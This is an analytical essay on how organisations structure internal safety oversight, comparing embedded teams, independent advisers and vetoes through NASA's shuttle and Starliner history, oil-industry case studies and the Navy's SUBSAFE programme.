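# Internal safety oversight: independent advisory functions and embedded safety teams

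## What internal safety oversight is and which design choices matter

Internal safety oversight is the checking of an organisation's hazardous work by people the organisation employs or appoints. Space agencies, navies, nuclear operators, oil companies, aircraft makers, banks and developers of large AI systems all do it in some form. An awkward difference from government regulation is that the organisation pays the people who check it. They oversee the operating unit, which is the plant, programme, business or product group that does the hazardous work and answers for its cost and schedule.

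An organisation setting up internal safety oversight has to decide where to place its safety staff and how much power to give them. A safety engineer inside the product team hears about problems informally, knows which tests the team quietly reran, and can suggest fixes while the design is still easy to change. But that engineer also depends on a manager with a deadline for appraisal and promotion. An engineer in a separate department can speak more freely but sees less, mostly the documents that the team chooses to send. The organisation can let safety staff advise and leave decisions to line managers, or it can give them a veto. Vetoes delay work and cost money, so it matters whether independent advice without a veto changes safety outcomes at all.

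### What "independence" covers

A safety team's independence can be technical, managerial or financial. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a handbook page on independent verification and validation (the checking of mission software by a separate team), quotes a standard that defines all three. Technical independence means that the reviewers took no part in developing the system. Managerial independence means that they belong to a different organisation from the developers, choose what to examine and how, and send their findings to programme managers without asking the developers' permission. Financial independence means that a group outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget. The reviewers need not hold the money, so long as nobody can use it to pressure them.

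A team can easily have one of these without the others. Comparing safety bodies across industries is easier with a slightly more detailed list of the features that matter: the reporting line, the budget, access to information, scope (one unit or all of them), power, and who hears an appeal.

The reporting line is the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, appraisal, pay and promotion, and organisation charts can mislead about it. For *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?*, Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo studied an oil and gas company in 2016 and 2017 by sitting in on meetings, interviewing staff and reading internal documents. Many large companies use a matrix, in which a plant's safety manager answers both to the head of the plant and to a corporate head of safety. In practice, they observe, one of the two is usually the real boss, who picks the person,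 sets the goals and judges the results. That boss has the solid line on the chart, and the other has a dotted line, which is only a channel for communication. At the company they studied, each unit's safety manager had a solid line to the local production boss and a dotted one to head office. Around the same time, the company centralised human resources, giving local HR managers a solid line to head office and a dotted one to local management.

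Budget and access are less visible on an organisation chart. A unit that pays for a reviewer's hours can decide how many hours the reviewer works. The right to see everything does little for reviewers who do not know where to look, and there are usually few reviewers. NASA says its development teams are orders of magnitude larger than the teams reviewing their software, so the reviewers analyse only the parts they judge riskiest.

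A reviewer's scope determines what they can compare. Monteiro and colleagues describe two production facilities of the same company with the same kind of safety system, which had to deliver a fluid at a set flow and pressure. One facility had two pumps and needed one; the other had three and needed two. Each lost its spare pump to repairs. Staff at the two-pump facility treated this as a change in risk, analysed it, and brought in an expensive temporary system as cover. Staff at the other filled in the form, concluded that nothing had changed because the two remaining pumps met the demand, and ran for almost two months without extra protection. The regulator noticed the contrast during inspections and shut the second facility down until it repaired the pump or assessed the risk properly. No corporate safety expert had taken part in the decision. Someone who covered both sites might well have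 caught the problem. The case illustrates how decentralisation can lead to such a lapse, but it is little guide to how often this happens, because the study sought out examples of decentralisation's effects at a single company.

An oversight function's power ranges from advisory authority (the right to review and recommend), to advice with a duty to respond (whoever rejects the advice must record the reasons or report the rejection higher up), to a veto (the power to stop an activity or withhold an approval it needs). The right to grant exceptions is also a form of power. At the oil company, senior engineers wrote the technical standards, but local managers approved departures from them. When the engineers made gas separation and flaring compulsory for a certain kind of well job, one regional unit did not have enough flaring equipment under its contract. Instead of changing the contract,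 the unit ran its own hazard analysis of a plan to release the separated gas into the open air, an arrangement that no version of the standard had covered. Monteiro and colleagues present this as the background to an accident that severely injured two operators.

Finally, someone has to hear appeals when people disagree about safety, and it matters whether that is the executive responsible for the schedule or the board or a regulator. Where nobody clearly has the final say, units can look for the opinion they prefer. Staff at the oil company would ask one group of experts and, if they disliked the answer, ask another. The experts began meeting informally to avoid contradicting each other.

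### Four basic designs

Most arrangements come close to one of four designs. In the simplest, the safety team is embedded in a unit, such as a plant or product group, and reports to the unit's manager, who decides the team's pay and tasks. The team sees a great deal of the unit's work, but it has to raise bad news with the person it inconveniences. If the corporate centre also has safety experts, they tend to become what Monteiro and colleagues call "just an advisory group", which the unit consults when it chooses.

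A second design keeps safety specialists in the operating unit but has them report to senior specialists outside it. Monteiro and colleagues (2020) recommend this in the companion paper to their case study, with a separate line of safety experts running to the top of the organisation. They want to combine the independence of a central function with the ability to spot trouble quickly on site. An obvious worry is that colleagues may stop confiding in someone who reports to head office.

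An independent advisory function sits outside the operating units, has its own reporting line and budget, and usually reviews many units. It can make recommendations and perhaps demand a written answer, but a line manager or chief executive makes the decision. An independent function with a veto has the same place in the organization, but it can also block certain activities by withholding approval or stop them by objecting. Real bodies mix these designs. For example, a veto may cover launches but not budgets, and an embedded engineer may also hold one.

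Companies more often describe their arrangements with the three lines model, which spread through finance after the crisis of 2007–2008. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which publishes the best-known version, assigns the first line to those who provide the product or service and manage its risks, the second to those who support, monitor and challenge them on risk, and the third to internal audit, which checks whether the whole system works. The lines are roles, and one person may hold both first-line and second-line roles. All four designs above belong mostly to the second line, which the IIA regards as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines. Internal audit is independent because it answers to the board, has unrestricted access to people and data, and may not take management decisions. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022)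 cites a 2015 survey of internal auditors in which 75% of the respondents who knew the model said that their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He also reports the criticism that the second line may see only what the first line shows it and not realise this, a concern that applies to every outside reviewer.

### Woods's four requirements

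After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, US congressional staff asked several outsiders, including David Woods of Ohio State University, to comment on NASA's plans for its safety office. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, recalls that the staff then asked him how to design such an organisation. He gave four requirements. A safety organisation should be independent, so that it can challenge senior management's assumptions about risk. It should be involved in everyday decisions, such as readiness reviews and the granting of waivers from technical standards. It should be informed, actively finding out how the work is really done and where it is heading. And it should be informative, using what it learns to change how the wider organisation sees its own risks and to direct effort to the weak spots.

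Woods adds that the four conflict, beginning with the first two. A fresh view requires some distance from the decisions under review, so people who help make those decisions every week are poorly placed to offer one. But managers who dislike what an independent office tells them can keep it away from the real decisions and, in his words, "busy tabulating irrelevant counts". Giving the office a place in senior management does not solve this and may make it worse, because the office can have access to the chief executive without knowing what is happening in day-to-day operations.

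Woods calls the resulting predicament "cold water and an empty gun". The cold water is the safety office's questions, which halt production. The gun is empty because the office has little to offer when line managers ask how to fix the problem within their deadline and budget. Managers learn to work around it. Just after an accident the office is bold and people listen, but as the memory fades, production pressure takes over again. Woods therefore wants the office to have funding that does not pass through headquarters, leaders appointed and held to account by someone outside the normal chain of command, and enough money of its own to help the units, for example by training them to respond to anomalies. He acknowledges that this is difficult, because an organisation's leaders would have to pay for a group whose job is to question them, and safety spending matters most when they can least afford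 it.

Woods, who had advised the accident investigators, is making an argument about design. He does not compare organisations that meet his requirements with organisations that do not. In support, he cites the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who found that overlapping authorities often manage fisheries and irrigation water well and that a single central authority does not. The analogy is only suggestive. The involvement he proposes also goes beyond advice, since an office that grants waivers can refuse them.

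### Formal and real authority

A safety body without a veto may still have power. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, and argues that real authority depends largely on who has information.

In their model a superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look alike until someone studies them. The superior learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e; each can raise the chance by working harder at it. A superior who has learned the facts picks her own favourite. One who has not accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e, without any formal right to decide. If the superior's favourite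 project is worth B to her, her expected return before the cost of her effort is

E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

where α, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, measures how far the subordinate's favourite also serves her. She defers because α is positive. If she believed that his proposals would generally hurt her, she would not.

Applied to a safety adviser, the model is fairly encouraging. It implies that a chief executive who cannot judge a technical warning, but trusts the people giving it, will often follow it. However, the model has only one adviser, whereas a real executive also hears from the operating unit, which usually knows the project better than anyone. The same logic also applies to a safety body with a veto. If its reviewers cannot tell a sound proposal from a bad one, they will approve most of them, and real authority will stay with the unit. Aghion and Tirole show that overload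 and urgency both make this more likely. The corporate safety department at the oil company had exactly one process safety expert doing technical work, with what Monteiro and colleagues call "an impossible workload". A veto would have increased that expert's formal authority more than their influence on decisions.

The timing of a veto also matters. Aghion and Tirole compare approval before a project starts with a right to stop it afterwards. If stopping is costly, the superior will use the right only when the expected loss is large, and will let smaller mistakes continue.

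A harder problem is that the power to overrule can reduce the supply of information it depends on. In the model, the subordinate may hold facts that would make the superior's investigation easier. He gains from sharing them only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of his best outcome that he can expect when she makes the choice, and e, as before, is his chance of knowing enough to get his way if she stays ignorant. When their interests diverge, β is low, so he does better by withholding the facts. An operating unit is in this position if it expects a safety body to use whatever the body learns to block the schedule.

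Aghion and Tirole answer this in a footnote. If some projects would harm the superior and she can verify evidence when she sees it, then even an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules the harmful projects out. On this reading, a veto gets the units to disclose information. How a veto affects candour therefore depends partly on the kind of evidence involved. A reviewer can demand a test result and check it, but can hardly demand that an engineer share unspoken unease.

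### A worked example

A review prevents harm in three steps. The reviewer has to see the problem (detection), say so (reporting), and be heeded (acceptance). Failure at any step is enough to let the harm through, so the chances multiply:

harm prevented = unsafe proposals × detection × reporting × acceptance

The figures below are invented and assume 10 unsafe proposals, all equally harmful. The embedded team reports to the unit. It sees most problems and its colleagues listen to it, but it keeps quiet half the time. The independent adviser sees fewer problems but almost always raises them, and managers accept six in ten of its objections.

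| Design | Detection | Reporting | Acceptance | Harm prevented, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Independent adviser | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Independent body with a veto | 0.5 | 0.95 | 1 | 4.8 |
| The same, when units hide information | 0.35 | 0.95 | 1 | 3.3 |

On these numbers the independent adviser does worst despite its candour, but the ranking could easily change. The adviser would overtake the embedded team if managers accepted a little over three-quarters of its objections instead of 60%, which a duty to respond might conceivably achieve. The veto beats the embedded team only while detection stays above about 0.38. Staff who sit in the unit but report outside it could do well without a veto, provided their colleagues still talk to them. They would prevent 4.6 if they kept the embedded team's detection of 0.8, spoke up 95% of the time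 and persuaded managers 60% of the time.

The sum includes only unsafe proposals, so it leaves out false alarms. If there are also 90 safe proposals and the reviewer wrongly objects to one in ten, a reviewer with a veto blocks nine good projects. An adviser who makes the same wrong objections blocks about five, and fewer if managers can tell good objections from bad ones, which is the best reason for leaving the decision with them. The sum also leaves out delay. Every proposal has to wait for review, including the harmless ones, and in some industries waiting creates its own dangers.

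The largest omission may be how the prospect of review changes what teams do beforehand. A team that expects hard questions will probably prepare for them, so some of the 10 unsafe proposals will never reach a reviewer. If three are eliminated this way, that is more than the independent adviser prevents in the table, yet a record of objections raised and accepted would not include them. Expecting review can also make people careless, because they rely on someone else to catch their mistakes. Schuett reports a common complaint that the three lines model has this effect, because when several people are in charge, no one really takes responsibility.

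## NASA: safety offices paid by the programmes they watched

NASA reorganised its safety staff after each of the three accidents that killed its spacecraft crews, in 1967, 1986 and 2003. Outside reviewers repeatedly said these staff needed more independence, and NASA gave them new offices and titles. But until the third accident, most of their funding still came from the programmes they were supposed to check.

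### Safety offices after Apollo and Challenger

In the early 1960s the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance. The office had disappeared from the organisation chart by 1963. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes what followed as a "loose federation", in which each programme's contractors and project offices assessed their own risks.

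In January 1967 a fire in a ground-test capsule killed three Apollo astronauts. Congress then created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a nine-member committee that reviews NASA's safety studies and operations plans but can only advise. Up to four members may be NASA employees, and the support staff generally are, but the panel is not part of the programmes it reviews. Congress also made NASA set up separate safety offices at headquarters and at each human spaceflight centre, with the agency's chief engineer in overall charge. These offices depended on the programmes they oversaw for their funding.

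In January 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch with seven people aboard. The presidential Rogers Commission found that schedule pressure had distorted decisions and that the process for clearing shuttles to fly was flawed. It did not expect either problem to improve without independent oversight, so it recommended a headquarters safety office with enough staff to do the job. The head of the office would report directly to the NASA Administrator and have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency.

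The Administrator, James Fletcher, created the office that July and abolished the post of chief engineer. The new head promptly began studies of in-flight anomalies, overtime and the lack of spare parts, but he did not have the direct authority the commission had asked for. Headquarters could write safety policy, but the people who examined the hardware did not report to it, and safety work across the agency still relied on programmes and centres for its budget.

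The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined the new arrangement in 1990 and concluded that "NASA did not have an independent and effective safety organization". NASA had concentrated on the headquarters office, and the safety offices at its field centres still drew most of their funds from the activities they oversaw. The auditors thought this might also restrict the centre safety managers' flexibility. They suggested that most NASA safety managers believed central funding would ensure independence. NASA had still not introduced central funding by 2003.

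In practice the shuttle programme bought safety services from the centres, so its budget determined how much checking it could have. This arrangement had advantages, since paying for safety work gave managers a reason to insist that it was useful, and the centres could put people where the programmes wanted them. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that programmes "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". At Kennedy Space Center, quality assurance staff sat within the directorate that prepared the shuttles for launch, and the board worried that they would become too familiar with the work to judge it.

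### A favourable review and several warnings

The shuttle programme's next large change was the Space Flight Operations Contract of 1996, which made a single contractor, United Space Alliance, responsible for much of the shuttle's day-to-day operation. The contractor would provide "oversight" of production and safety, while NASA would keep "insight" through reviews and metrics. This meant NASA staff would inspect less hardware and read more reports. The agency eventually cut its mandatory inspection points by more than half.

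The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel reviewed the contract in November 1996, while NASA was putting it into effect. It concluded that the effort to streamline the shuttle programme "has not inadvertently created unacceptable flight or ground risks". The accident board later took nearly the opposite view, finding that experienced engineers had changed jobs, less experienced people had moved into management roles, and NASA had come to depend on the contractor to find and resolve problems.

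Both judgements may have been right when they were made, since the effects took years to appear. Even so, the panel's review is some evidence that independence is not enough. Shuttle managers did not set the panel members' pay and could not end their careers, so the members had little reason to keep quiet. But the main danger of the change they were reviewing was a slow loss of skill, and little of that was visible in 1996. Their approval may also have made it easier for managers to continue with the change.

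In 1999, after several close calls, NASA chartered the Shuttle Independent Assessment Team to review the shuttle's subsystems and maintenance. The team found that the programme was using past success to justify accepting more risk, and that the desire to cut costs was eroding its ability to manage risk. Workers were hearing that NASA wanted fewer staff and more flights. The team also concluded that the safety organisation was not independent enough. NASA responded by forming the Integrated Action Team to plan improvements, and much of its advice concerned openness, training and better communication. The accident board found the same communication problems in 2003.

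The advisers saw the problem and reported it plainly. NASA wrote a response but did not change who paid the safety staff.

By July 2002 a 14-member task force, supported by the RAND Corporation, was considering how NASA might contract out more of the shuttle programme. The task force told NASA that the agency lacked a truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed that NASA, the operating contractor and a new independent safety body each hold a "key" to launch approval, so that any of them could stop a launch by withholding its key. No such arrangement was in place when Columbia launched on its last flight about six months later.

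The headquarters safety office arguably had a veto, since it signed the certificate of flight readiness. NASA also told the accident board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, although the board found that the agency did not work that way. But the safety office had no separate basis for refusing to sign. Before each launch, its head received a safety assessment organised by a division chief at Johnson Space Center in Houston. The same man represented the centre, the programme and headquarters at important points in the safety process, and he advised the programme's safety manager. In effect, NASA asked him for an independent opinion of his own activities. Its inspector general had already criticised overlapping safety jobs at Johnson in 2001.

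Aghion and Tirole would call a signature under these conditions formal authority without real authority. The third key might have given its holder real authority if the holder also had analysts and money. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the third key was an imperfect solution, but agreed that an independent function should be able to shut down launch preparations and intervene after launch when something went wrong.

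### What the safety staff did during Columbia's last flight

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck and breached the leading edge of the left wing. On 1 February, as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere, hot gas came through the hole and melted the wing's structure from inside, and all seven astronauts died.

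Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance matter. Two flights before Columbia's last, a large piece from the same part of the tank hit one of the solid rocket boosters. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers accepted the strike by restating earlier assessments, and nobody challenged the weak argument. Nobody mentioned the strike at Columbia's review. During Columbia's flight, the chair of the mission management team looked up the old rationale and called it "lousy" in an e-mail.

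Engineers who saw the launch film were worried and wanted pictures of the wing in orbit. Shuttle managers refused the request from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, so the team had to prove that the damage was dangerous without the images that might have shown it. To estimate the damage, the team relied on a software tool called Crater, although the piece of foam was about 400 times larger than the objects Crater was designed to model. The Boeing engineers in Houston who ran the tool had only recently taken over the work from a more experienced group in California. In October 2002 the programme had predicted in its own risk assessment that moving Boeing functions between the two sites would make missions riskier for about a year.

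A safety reviewer could have questioned this analysis without knowing anything about foam, because an inexperienced team was using a tool far outside its limits, soon after the programme had identified the handover as a risk. Yet the safety staff provided no extra oversight, and nobody called the engineers in California.

NASA had safety staff in all the places where they might have raised concerns: the Debris Assessment Team, the room where engineers evaluated the mission's problems, and the mission management team. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they were "largely silent" in all three because they lacked resources and capability of their own. Safety staff who cannot run an analysis themselves can only approve the programme's work or argue against it in a meeting where the other side nearly always has more data.

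The only concern came from ordinary engineers, and little of it reached the people in charge. Engineers at Johnson and at Langley Research Center in Virginia exchanged anxious e-mails but did not send them to the mission management team. The Debris Assessment Team's findings took 40 minutes to present at a lower-level meeting, even after cuts to fit the schedule, but the management team spent three minutes on them.

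It is hard to say what a veto would have accomplished here. Someone with a veto could have grounded the shuttle after the earlier foam strike, but only if they saw foam as dangerous, and hardly anyone at NASA did. Once Columbia was in orbit, there was no launch to block. The useful power at that stage was the authority to order photographs or tests without first having to persuade others. The board similarly says that, in a strong safety culture, safety experts would have had the authority before the flight to test how well the wing panels withstood impact, as the board itself did afterwards.

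All of this evidence comes from investigators who already knew that Columbia had been lost. The same safety offices, funded the same way, had been in place for most of the 87 shuttle flights between the Challenger and Columbia disasters, all of which returned their crews safely. One disaster in that many flights cannot establish how much it mattered who funded the offices, compared with budgets, schedules or the design of the tank. The funding is still worth taking seriously because reviewers had pointed to the lack of independence in 1990, 1999 and 2002, before the loss of Columbia could influence their judgement.

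### The board's remedy

The board wanted to take certain decisions away from the shuttle programme, rather than recommend stronger safety advice. At the time, the programme held authority over schedule, cost, safety, technical requirements and exceptions to those requirements. The board asked for an independent technical authority with sole power to grant waivers from technical standards. This office would decide what counted as an anomaly, carry out hazard analyses across the whole shuttle and independently verify that each launch was ready. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board had been impressed by Navy submarine programmes and independent checks on Air Force launches.

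The number of waivers may explain why the Columbia Accident Investigation Board cared so much about who grants them. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of these, and more than 36% of the waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. It granted waivers when it could not redesign or replace a part, so a waiver was not necessarily reckless. But a manager with a launch date to meet has an obvious reason to decide that a redesign is impossible.

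The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office should command the shuttle programme's whole safety organisation and have its own budget. At the time, the office could advise safety staff but not direct them. Troxell, in *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Synopsis*, counts 29 recommendations. Most of those NASA had to carry out before the shuttle flew again concerned the accident's physical cause. The organisational changes were conditions for continuing to fly in the longer term, so they were easier to postpone.

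At a September 2003 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Science's *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), the committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, complained that NASA was advertising changes to its safety organisation that did not appear to address the board's findings. NASA's own reviewers accepted those findings. The Diaz Team's *Organizational Structure* concluded that safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence, and that the problem extended beyond the shuttle programme to the whole agency.

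NASA's first version of the technical authority made senior experts, called technical warrant holders, responsible for technical decisions. Their managers and budgets were separate from the programmes. They got much of their information from "trusted agents", engineers who worked on the projects and also for the warrant holders.

### A simulation of the technical authority

NASA asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to help assess this new structure. The researchers doubted that a reorganisation alone would last. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) argued that the protections NASA had introduced after Challenger slowly degraded until the same pressures contributed to the loss of Columbia. The researchers wanted to know whether the technical authority would degrade too.

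The results appear in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005). System dynamics represents an organisation as a set of quantities, such as schedule pressure, staff experience and risk, with equations for how each affects the others over time. The method is good at showing feedback. In the team's first, simple model, each successful launch raised expectations, which increased the pressure to launch more often. That pressure, together with budget cuts, reduced safety work. Accidents usually took years to follow, so the reductions looked harmless and managers had reason to make more. Risk therefore rose gradually while the programme appeared to be doing well.

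In a more detailed model, the team approximated the technical authority by assuming better reporting, better safety reviews and more power for safety decision-makers. Risk fell considerably, which is unsurprising because the team had assumed these improvements from the start. A more informative question is whether such improvements would last.

To examine this, Dulac and colleagues built a model of nine connected parts. One dealt with risk, including incidents, inspections and the programme's response to anomalies. Seven others covered safety funding, the skills and number of safety staff, the quality of their work, the launch rate, the ageing of the shuttles, learning from incidents, and management's perception of success. The ninth represented the technical authority, including its workload, prestige, power and ability to attract good people. They ran the model 200 times, randomly varying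 the assumptions about the technical authority by up to 30% either way.

In more than 75% of the runs, the authority gained influence quickly and kept risk low for a long time. Its effectiveness later declined, because success led to complacency and resources moved to more urgent work, but the decline eventually levelled off. In the example the team describes, no serious incident or accident occurred until around month 850, roughly 70 years after the start.

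In the remaining runs, the authority lacked some combination of resources, staff and support, and it rose at first and then collapsed. As more incidents needed investigation, the trusted agents, who already had project work to do, had less time for each one. They cut corners, their investigations led to weaker fixes, and the backlog became harder to reduce. Eventually accidents became more frequent. NASA then put more money into safety, but the warrant holders had already lost their credibility and could not use it effectively. Overwhelmed by problems, the authority and the safety staff issued large numbers of waivers to keep the shuttles flying.

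The last of these results matters most for the question of the veto, because in the failed runs the authority kept its right to refuse waivers, but its staff had too much to do and too little standing to keep refusing. A count of waivers would have given little warning, because waivers began to accumulate noticeably only when risk was already rising fast. The number of open investigations rose earlier, but it would mislead if people were not reporting their problems to the authority. The team thought the best early sign might be whether the authority could still recruit the most respected engineers, since employees have a good idea of which jobs carry influence.

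The model also exposed a gap in NASA's design. Warrant holders were protected from programme budgets and schedules, but the trusted agents who supplied their information were not, and many of these agents still worked for the projects under review. This was a milder version of the pre-Columbia problem that the board had identified.

The simulation is best read as a careful argument about how such an authority could fail. The 75% figure depends on the starting assumptions and on the choice to vary them by 30%, so it does not estimate NASA's chance of success. The team based the model on Leveson's long association with NASA, interviews, books and accident reports. They checked that each part behaved sensibly on its own, which is a much weaker test than predicting what a real organisation will do. NASA's technical authority programme helped pay for the research, so this study of independent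 oversight received money from the office it was assessing. The researchers still reported many ways that office could fail.

### Technical authorities inside the programmes

NASA soon replaced the warrant-holder system with three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Each has a chief at headquarters, and the authority passes down through the agency to specialists who work inside programmes and projects. These specialists attend the programme's meetings and see its data, but people outside it pay them and judge their performance. The design resembles what Monteiro and colleagues recommended for the oil industry.

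A programme manager still runs the programme and answers for its cost and schedule, but needs approval for any exception to a technical requirement from whoever is responsible for that requirement. When a decision leaves a risk to people's safety, the relevant technical authority must agree that the risk is acceptable, and the people who will bear it must consent. The technical authority's role is therefore more than advisory, though its power covers particular decisions rather than the whole programme.

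If the manager and the technical authority cannot agree, they take the matter to the next level of management, and if necessary up to the Administrator. Under NASA's rules, they should preferably settle it before anyone acts, but the manager may proceed in the meantime at his or her own risk after informing the levels above. An objection can therefore slow a programme and draw senior attention to it without stopping it.

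Other employees can use the formal dissent process. Someone who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask higher management to review it. In a review, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their competing positions and their reasons, and present them together. The dissenter receives the decision in writing. Management therefore has to respond, and the process would have given engineers worried about Columbia a recognised way past their immediate managers. Dissenters must still disagree openly with the people they work with every day.

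NASA also created the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC) in 2003. Its specialists come from different disciplines, from across NASA's centres and from outside the agency, and they study hard technical problems in any programme. Programme managers and individual engineers with concerns can ask for its help. The NESC has central funding, so it can run its own tests and analyses without needing the programme concerned to pay for them. It can't veto that programme's decisions, but it offers the technical capacity that safety staff lacked during Columbia's flight. Managers also have a reason to talk to the NESC before a disagreement, because it can help them solve the problem. Woods thought that safety offices usually had too little of this kind of help to offer.

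### Starliner

The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule strained these arrangements. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to develop separate spacecraft to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one if the other ran into trouble. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020, but Boeing struggled, as NASASpaceFlight's *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026) recounts. On the first uncrewed flight, in 2019, a clock error put the capsule in the wrong orbit and ten thrusters failed. In 2021, 13 of 24 oxidiser valves stuck shut before a planned launch. The second uncrewed flight, in May 2022, went largely to plan, but the service module lost three more thrusters.

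Starliner launched with Barry Wilmore and Sunita Williams aboard in June 2024, on a mission planned to last about eight to 14 days. More thrusters failed as it approached the station, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. The crew and controllers restored control and docked. After months of tests and analysis, NASA brought Starliner home empty, and the two astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule after 286 days in space.

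In February 2026 NASA published a report of more than 300 pages on its investigation of the Starliner flight. NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that the most troubling failure was in decision-making and leadership. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) describes a long list of technical problems that NASA had not fully understood but had still judged acceptable for flight. As with the foam, managers had seen a fault before, nothing terrible had happened, and they flew again without a full explanation.

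One staff member told the investigators that managers filtered out or dismissed input that did not suit the desired outcome. Another said, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed." Others described shouting in meetings. Isaacman said that advocacy within NASA for a programme with two working spacecraft had "exceeded reasonable bounds". FOX 35 Orlando's *Boeing Starliner* (2026) reports that the investigators concluded that the wish to keep two providers influenced engineering and operational decisions before and during the flight.

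These accounts are a serious problem for the idea that separate pay and a formal route for dissent will make people heard, because NASA had both by then. An engineer who doesn't fear losing money or a job may still decide that another objection is pointless. But the investigators quoted staff anonymously, so it is unclear how many of them were technical authorities or had tried to file a formal dissent. A few remarks also cannot show how common the experience was.

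NASA was more cautious with Starliner in the summer of 2024 than it had been during Columbia's flight, when managers refused to obtain photographs. It tested thrusters on the ground in New Mexico, reviewed the evidence at length, and decided not to put the astronauts back on the capsule. Starliner landed safely without a crew, but the risk may still have been too high to justify carrying them.

After the Starliner test flight, NASA initially let the Commercial Crew Program, which oversees the spacecraft's development, investigate itself, according to Wattles (2026) in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a ‘Type A mishap’*. Isaacman called this inconsistent with NASA's safety culture. The independent investigators also found weaknesses in the agency's model for overseeing the contractor. NASA has now classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpacePolicyOnline's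 *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) attributes the classification to some $200 million in costs, against a threshold of $2 million, and to what might have happened if the capsule had failed to dock. Isaacman was careful not to equate the flight with the loss of Challenger or Columbia.

Nearly 60 years after the Apollo fire, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel still has no veto. It has access to Congress, and in February 2026 Isaacman told NASA's workforce that the panel would brief lawmakers on the Starliner affair within a week. The panel had scrutinised Starliner for years, but NASA still launched two people on the capsule, which Isaacman says should not have carried a crew. He has since said that NASA will fly no more astronauts on Starliner until it and Boeing have understood and corrected the technical causes and fully qualified the propulsion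 system. The next flight will carry no crew, according to CBS News' *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight* (2026). Astronauts will fly on it in 2028 at the earliest because the safety redesigns will take months or years, according to the Associated Press' *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026).

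## Navy submarines and Air Force launches: independent approval and independent advice

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board based its case for a technical authority partly on three organisations that had mostly avoided accidents in dangerous work. Two are US Navy programmes. SUBSAFE certifies that submarines can keep the sea out, and Naval Reactors is responsible for the fleet's nuclear propulsion. The third, the Aerospace Corporation, is a non-profit company that checks rockets for the Air Force. The Navy's engineers control technical requirements and waivers, but the Aerospace Corporation can only advise, so the examples allow a rough comparison between advice and a veto.

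### What SUBSAFE requires

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people aboard. The exact cause is unknown. Sullivan (2003), then in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard visit, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, provided the tests did not delay the submarine. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were similar, the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and Thresher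 lost propulsion. Ice probably blocked the air pipes to the ballast tanks, so the crew could not make the submarine light enough to rise.

The shipyard had therefore found strong evidence of a problem before Thresher sailed, but its inspectors apparently could not delay the submarine to test the other joints. The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. The programme covers only the structures and equipment that keep water out or help a submarine recover from flooding. Other Navy programmes deal with fire, weapons and reactors, so SUBSAFE's record does not include a serious fire aboard USS Bonefish in 1988.

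Certification depends on what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which includes weld records, pressure tests, and the signatures of the people who did the work. Sullivan told Congress that the Navy could not certify a submarine without such records, however well the shipyard had built it. The Navy keeps them for the life of the submarine. Anyone who later opens up a certified part must record what they did and show that they restored it properly. If a crew or shipyard misses a required inspection, the Navy can forbid the submarine to dive.

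Three offices at the Naval Sea Systems Command share responsibility for the process. Programme managers manage cost and schedule and assemble the evidence. A technical authority sets requirements and decides on exceptions. A safety and quality assurance office runs SUBSAFE and audits the organisations that do the work. NASA (2002) studied this arrangement with the Navy safety office shortly before Columbia's last flight and found that programme managers could not adapt a safety requirement unless both other offices agreed.

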